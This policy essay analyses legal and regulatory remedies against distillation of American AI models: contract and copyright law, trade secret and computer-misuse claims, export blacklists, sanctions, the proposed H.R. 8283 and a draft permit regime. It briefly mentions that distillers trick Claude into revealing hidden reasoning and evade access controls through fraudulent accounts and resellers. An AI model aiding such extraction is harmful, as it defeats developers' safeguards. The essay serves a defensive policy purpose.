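Acceptance is the easiest to show. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that terms bind users who click to accept them, but terms merely posted on a site do not. Notices beside a sign-in button fall in between. Anthropic makes users accept its terms to open a Claude account, while ChatGPT had a sign-in notice when Henderson and Lemley wrote.

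The terms probably do not bind a stranger who trains on answers that customers have posted online. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in.

Even terms that a customer has accepted can be unenforceable. A company can usually choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it makes access depend on a promise not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a court refused to dismiss a claim that LinkedIn gave companies better access to its data if they signed such promises. This threatens bans on training "competing" models, but is much less of a threat to a rule about dangerous abilities.

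Copyright law is the other obstacle. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. A company that cannot copyright its model's outputs may therefore be unable to use a contract to gain the same control over them. The courts disagree about this:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts have followed it.
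- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius said Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. It did not own the lyrics, and the court held that the Copyright Act overrode its claim.

An AI company that sued a distiller would be in much the same position as Genius, because it would also be complaining about the copying of text it does not own. Henderson and Lemley think the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, are open to this argument. The uncertainty about the Ninth matters a great deal because that circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

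The two professors conclude that AI developers' terms may not be enforceable in general, and that terms restricting competition are the least likely to be. They would prefer that statutes, rather than these terms, separate good uses from bad. Their conclusion is a prediction, since no developer has tested the terms in court, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on the terms in the meantime.

The clause on Model A's outputs relies partly on contracts, because it makes the holder pass the duty to give notice on to its customers. The permit should therefore require each customer to click to accept that duty. Congress could also write the duty into a federal licensing statute, which the Copyright Act would not override. A state permit might face the same challenge as a contract, although a rule based on danger looks less like copyright than a general ban on copying does.

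### Copyright, trade secrets and computer misuse

A provider can bring a copyright claim against people who never accepted its terms, but it must own the copyright in something they copied. Henderson and Lemley find no good candidate. The US Copyright Office requires human creative control, which an AI company hardly has over what its model writes for a customer. The model's weights come from a largely automatic process, and someone who trains on the model's outputs does not copy the weights. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, but that person doesn't need to copy it.

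A provider could argue instead that a model is a derivative work of the text it learned from. But authors are making that argument against AI companies, so a provider that won with it could lose much more when authors sue it.

To win a trade secret claim, the provider has to prove that it kept the information secret and that the distiller obtained it by improper means. The law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. It is unclear whether training on outputs counts as reverse engineering, and courts are split on whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering. It is hard to call answers secret when they are sold to any customer. The claim would be stronger for hidden reasoning, because Anthropic encrypts it and distillers have to trick Claude into revealing it.

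The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of unauthorised access to a computer. Stolen payment cards and false identities would help prove this, but it would be much harder to prove against a customer who paid honestly and later trained on the answers. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, thinks neither this Act nor trade secret law is likely to be enough against large state-linked campaigns. A defendant with no American assets could also ignore the judgment in any of these lawsuits.

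### Blacklists and sanctions

The Commerce Department's Entity List is a blacklist of foreign companies. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover, and officials normally refuse to grant one. A committee of officials from several departments chooses the companies without a trial.

The committee needs much less proof than a court. In November 2026 it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

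No company appears to have been added to the list for distillation. DeepSeek came closest to being listed for any reason. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, the committee approved adding it and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The official case against DeepSeek included allegations that it supported China's military and intelligence services. In mid-November 2026, Hansen was still urging the government to list the companies accused of distillation.

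A listing would mainly cut off chips and software. Hansen also expects it to make American AI companies refuse the listed company's traffic. That depends on whether remote use of a model counts as an export, and the department said for years that it does not. Even if American companies did refuse the traffic, little would change, because Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese companies and the accused distillers got access through resellers.

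Sanctions are a stronger measure, since the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze a foreign company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July against Chinese laboratories that had built models on "theft". No sanctions for distillation appear to have followed.

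In November the Commerce Department instead issued a rule that limits sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure on Chinese developers from both the government and American rivals. Officials can apply a chip rule without proving distillation, but it cannot prevent small-scale distillation, which needs very few chips.

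| Remedy | What the accuser must show | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Nothing, in practice | Account holders | Distillers open new accounts or change provider |
| Contract claim | Acceptance, enforceable terms and a breach | Customers who accepted the terms | Competition and copyright law may defeat the terms |
| Copyright claim | Ownership of the copied work | Anyone who copied it | The provider probably owns no such work |
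| Trade secret claim | Secrecy and improper means | Anyone who took the secret | The law allows reverse engineering |
| Computer-misuse claim | Unauthorised access | Whoever gained the access | It misses honest customers who later train on answers |
| Entity List | A risk to US security or foreign policy | Listed companies, through their suppliers | Diplomacy can block a listing |
| Sanctions | Grounds for using emergency powers | Foreign companies that deal with Americans | Innocent American partners also lose business |

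### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum to government departments, NSTM-4, that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times quotes him, but said they could perform comparably on some benchmarks at lower cost.

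The memorandum makes four commitments, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises. The government would:

- share information with American AI companies about the methods and people involved
- help the companies to coordinate their defences
- develop best practices with industry
- explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable

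Kratsios named no company in the memorandum, according to Defense One (2026), and announced no penalties. The Next Web noted that President Trump was due to meet President Xi three weeks later. But on 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In July Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

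The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI made some progress on information and best practices. The fourth commitment has led to threats but apparently no penalty.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The owner must be American, and the attacker must do one of three things:

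- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to build or improve another model

Because any one of these is enough, what counts as an attack can depend on a private company's terms. Google's general ban is broader than OpenAI's, so the same harmless research project could count as an attack on Google's model but not on OpenAI's. Either company could change that by editing the terms on its website.

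The bill mainly targets entities in China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who attempts such an attack. Read literally, the definition covers a doctoral student in Paris who broke the same Google terms, but not an American student who did the same. A separate definition covers foreign resellers who knowingly provide accounts to get around location limits, with an exception for services that only help people reach the open internet.

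Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, timing and coordination, their focus on particular abilities, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic uses much the same signs, but they can have innocent explanations.

| Time after enactment | Duty in the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| 180 days | The State Department completes an assessment of who has attacked American models and who has supplied accounts |
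| 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress, with annual updates for three years, and publishes best practices |
| 210 days | The Entity List committee votes on whether to list attackers and resellers |
| Continuing | The State Department publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years |

The vote covers only companies that officials identify through later, routine assessments, and apparently only attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. If the first assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover 30 days of conduct. A company accused in 2026 would have time to stop, although the committee could still list it under existing powers.

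The president would also be allowed, but not required, to freeze the property of any company that officials identified, including those in the first assessment. Just Security defends this discretion because it gives the administration something to bargain with. The stalled DeepSeek listing suggests that an administration can also give up the penalty in a deal.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million over about five years and affect very few additional people and companies. The full House had apparently not passed it by mid-November. It could still become law as part of the annual defence bill, but otherwise it lapses on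 3 January 2027.

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The standards would concern entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and others that NIST's director designates. The bill has had no reported progress since. A NIST definition could still be useful to H.R. 8283, because a public agency, rather than company lawyers, would distinguish attacks from ordinary research.

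### Objections to a ban

American AI companies trained their models on other people's work, often without permission, and defend this as fair use, an exception in US copyright law. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes Henderson and Lemley, who see "a certain hypocrisy" in these companies trying to stop others from training on their models' outputs. Those who train on the outputs may have the stronger legal position, because the outputs probably have no copyright owner, whereas many of the books and articles used to train the first models did.

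Supporters of penalties reply that the offence is fraud. Fedasiuk wants sanctions for laboratories that use deception on an industrial scale, but not for distillation itself, which every AI laboratory uses. This partly answers the Chinese government's defence of distillation as a neutral technique, but does not address the government's complaint that American companies took Chinese material too.

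A permit condition is easier to defend against the charge of hypocrisy, because its purpose is to control dangerous abilities rather than to protect the holder's investment. It also binds the holder, which cannot freely train a successor on its own model's outputs.

Competition is a more serious concern. Fedasiuk argues that a world without distillation would protect two or three leading laboratories and disadvantage everyone else. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Such a penalty would discourage a provider from keeping a ban that it expected courts to reject but that still frightened its customers.

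The clause for Model A leaves approvals to the authority, so the holder cannot veto a competitor. But it also sends customers' notices through the holder, so the holder would learn what its competitors plan to train. Customers should be able to file directly with the authority, and the holder should receive only confirmation that they have filed.

Broad wording could also catch legitimate research. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports H.R. 8283 but wants four amendments:

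1. Define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, instead of a breach of company terms.
2. Publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the attackers list, even if the sources stay secret.
3. Protect open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.
4. Explain how the government's own AI development complies with the standards in the bill.

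The second amendment to the bill is the most urgent because the bill, as introduced, gives a company no right to reply before its name appears on a public website, and much of the evidence would come from the company's competitors. The fourth amendment responds to the Defense Department, which wants models without usage limits on lawful military work. Maldonado accepts that distilling a lawfully bought model differs from fraud, but would like the law to make the difference explicit.

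Her first amendment would protect the student in Paris, but it would not let a safety regulator sanction a customer who used a real name and a valid card to collect hacking examples from Model A. That customer would commit no fraud, but might train a very dangerous model. Congress could reasonably limit sanctions to fraud if a licensing law separately restricted training on dangerous outputs.

Penalties also come too late once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies, such as those of Kimi K3. Just Security cites research that other Chinese laboratories adopt the extracted abilities from such releases, and penalties on any one company would not reach those laboratories. Sanctions would also create problems for American companies that have built products on Chinese open models. Fedasiuk expects that stopping these campaigns would slow Chinese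 progress without halting it. A penalty can still discourage the next campaign, but only if distillers expect to be penalized.

### A permit holder and a foreign company

A permit holder has more to lose. Harrigan claims that a distiller can follow the leading companies for 5 to 10% of their spending. At 10%, distilling a model like Model A instead of training it for $17 million would save about $15 million.

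Suppose Model A's holder could save that amount by training a successor on the model's outputs without approval. If the holder uses its full monthly allowance of 5 × 10^13 tokens and sells half of them at $1 per million, a three-month suspension would cost it $75 million in revenue. The expected loss would exceed the saving if the chance of being caught and suspended were above 20%. Inspectors who can read the holder's training records might catch enough violations to raise the chance above that level.

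The threat of losing a permit cannot deter a foreign company that never held one, and inspectors cannot enter its offices. If the company saw a 5% chance of being blacklisted, the listing would have to cost it more than $300 million to outweigh the same saving. After the DeepSeek decision, it might put the chance below 5%.

The authority can also act earlier against a permit holder, while the new model is still on the holder's computers. These paragraphs would make use of that:

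1. The holder shall not publish or transfer the weights of a derived model that needs approval until the authority has tested it and released it from Model A's conditions.
2. If the holder trains such a model without approval, it shall stop using the model and preserve its weights and training records for inspection.
3. The authority may order the holder to delete the model and any copies or successors made from it.
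4. The authority may also impose a fine of up to three times the training cost that the holder avoided. For a serious or repeated breach, it may suspend the holder's internal use of Model A, then sales to new customers, and finally all use.
5. Before a full suspension, the authority shall allow existing customers 30 days to move to another service, unless the delay would create a serious risk.

The gradual suspension in paragraph 4 makes the threat more believable. An authority might hesitate to cut off hospitals and businesses over a training offence, but it could stop the holder's own research the same day. The holder would still want to avoid this, since it uses its model internally to develop the next one.

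### What an international agreement would have to add

Maldonado wants common rules with the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, France and other allies. Such rules could close resellers' routes through those countries, but they would not bind a developer in China. An agreement that included China would need at least three things that American law cannot provide.

The first is mutual recognition, under which each country would act on another's finding that a developer had broken the rule. The countries would need a shared definition that did not depend on American companies' terms. A token limit, such as the 10 million in Model A's clause, would apply equally to an American company that trained on a Chinese model's outputs. China would probably not accept findings based only on Anthropic's logs, so a joint team would have to confirm them.

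That team would need the right to carry out inspections. Inspections based only on training compute, as in the MIRI draft, would miss small student models, so evidence such as linked accounts or planted marks should also justify an inspection. Each side would have to open its companies' training records to the team, even when a company regards its data as its most valuable secret.

Finally, the agreement would need a rule for models that developers have already distilled. Deleting private copies is possible, but a public model's weights will remain in circulation. If outputs from a public distilled model continued to count as outputs of the original teacher, thousands of developers who trained on them could break the rule without knowing it. A workable compromise might read:

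1. A developer that declares an existing distilled model within 180 days, with the teachers and the approximate number of tokens it used, pays no penalty for having trained it.
2. Private models remain subject to testing. The developer shall not publish their weights before the tests are complete.
3. Outputs of a model whose weights were public before the cut-off date do not count as outputs of its teacher, except those that give practical help with cyberattacks or weapons.
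4. A developer that hides a distilled model loses the exemption, and every party shall refuse it permits until it has submitted to inspection.

The cut-off should be the day the governments announce the talks. If it were the day the agreement took effect, every developer would have a reason to collect as many outputs as possible, and publish its weights, during the negotiations. Companies whose models supplied the outputs would object to the amnesty because it lets distillers keep what they gained. But without it, developers would have little reason to declare models they had already trained on those outputs, and inspectors would have to find each one themselves.
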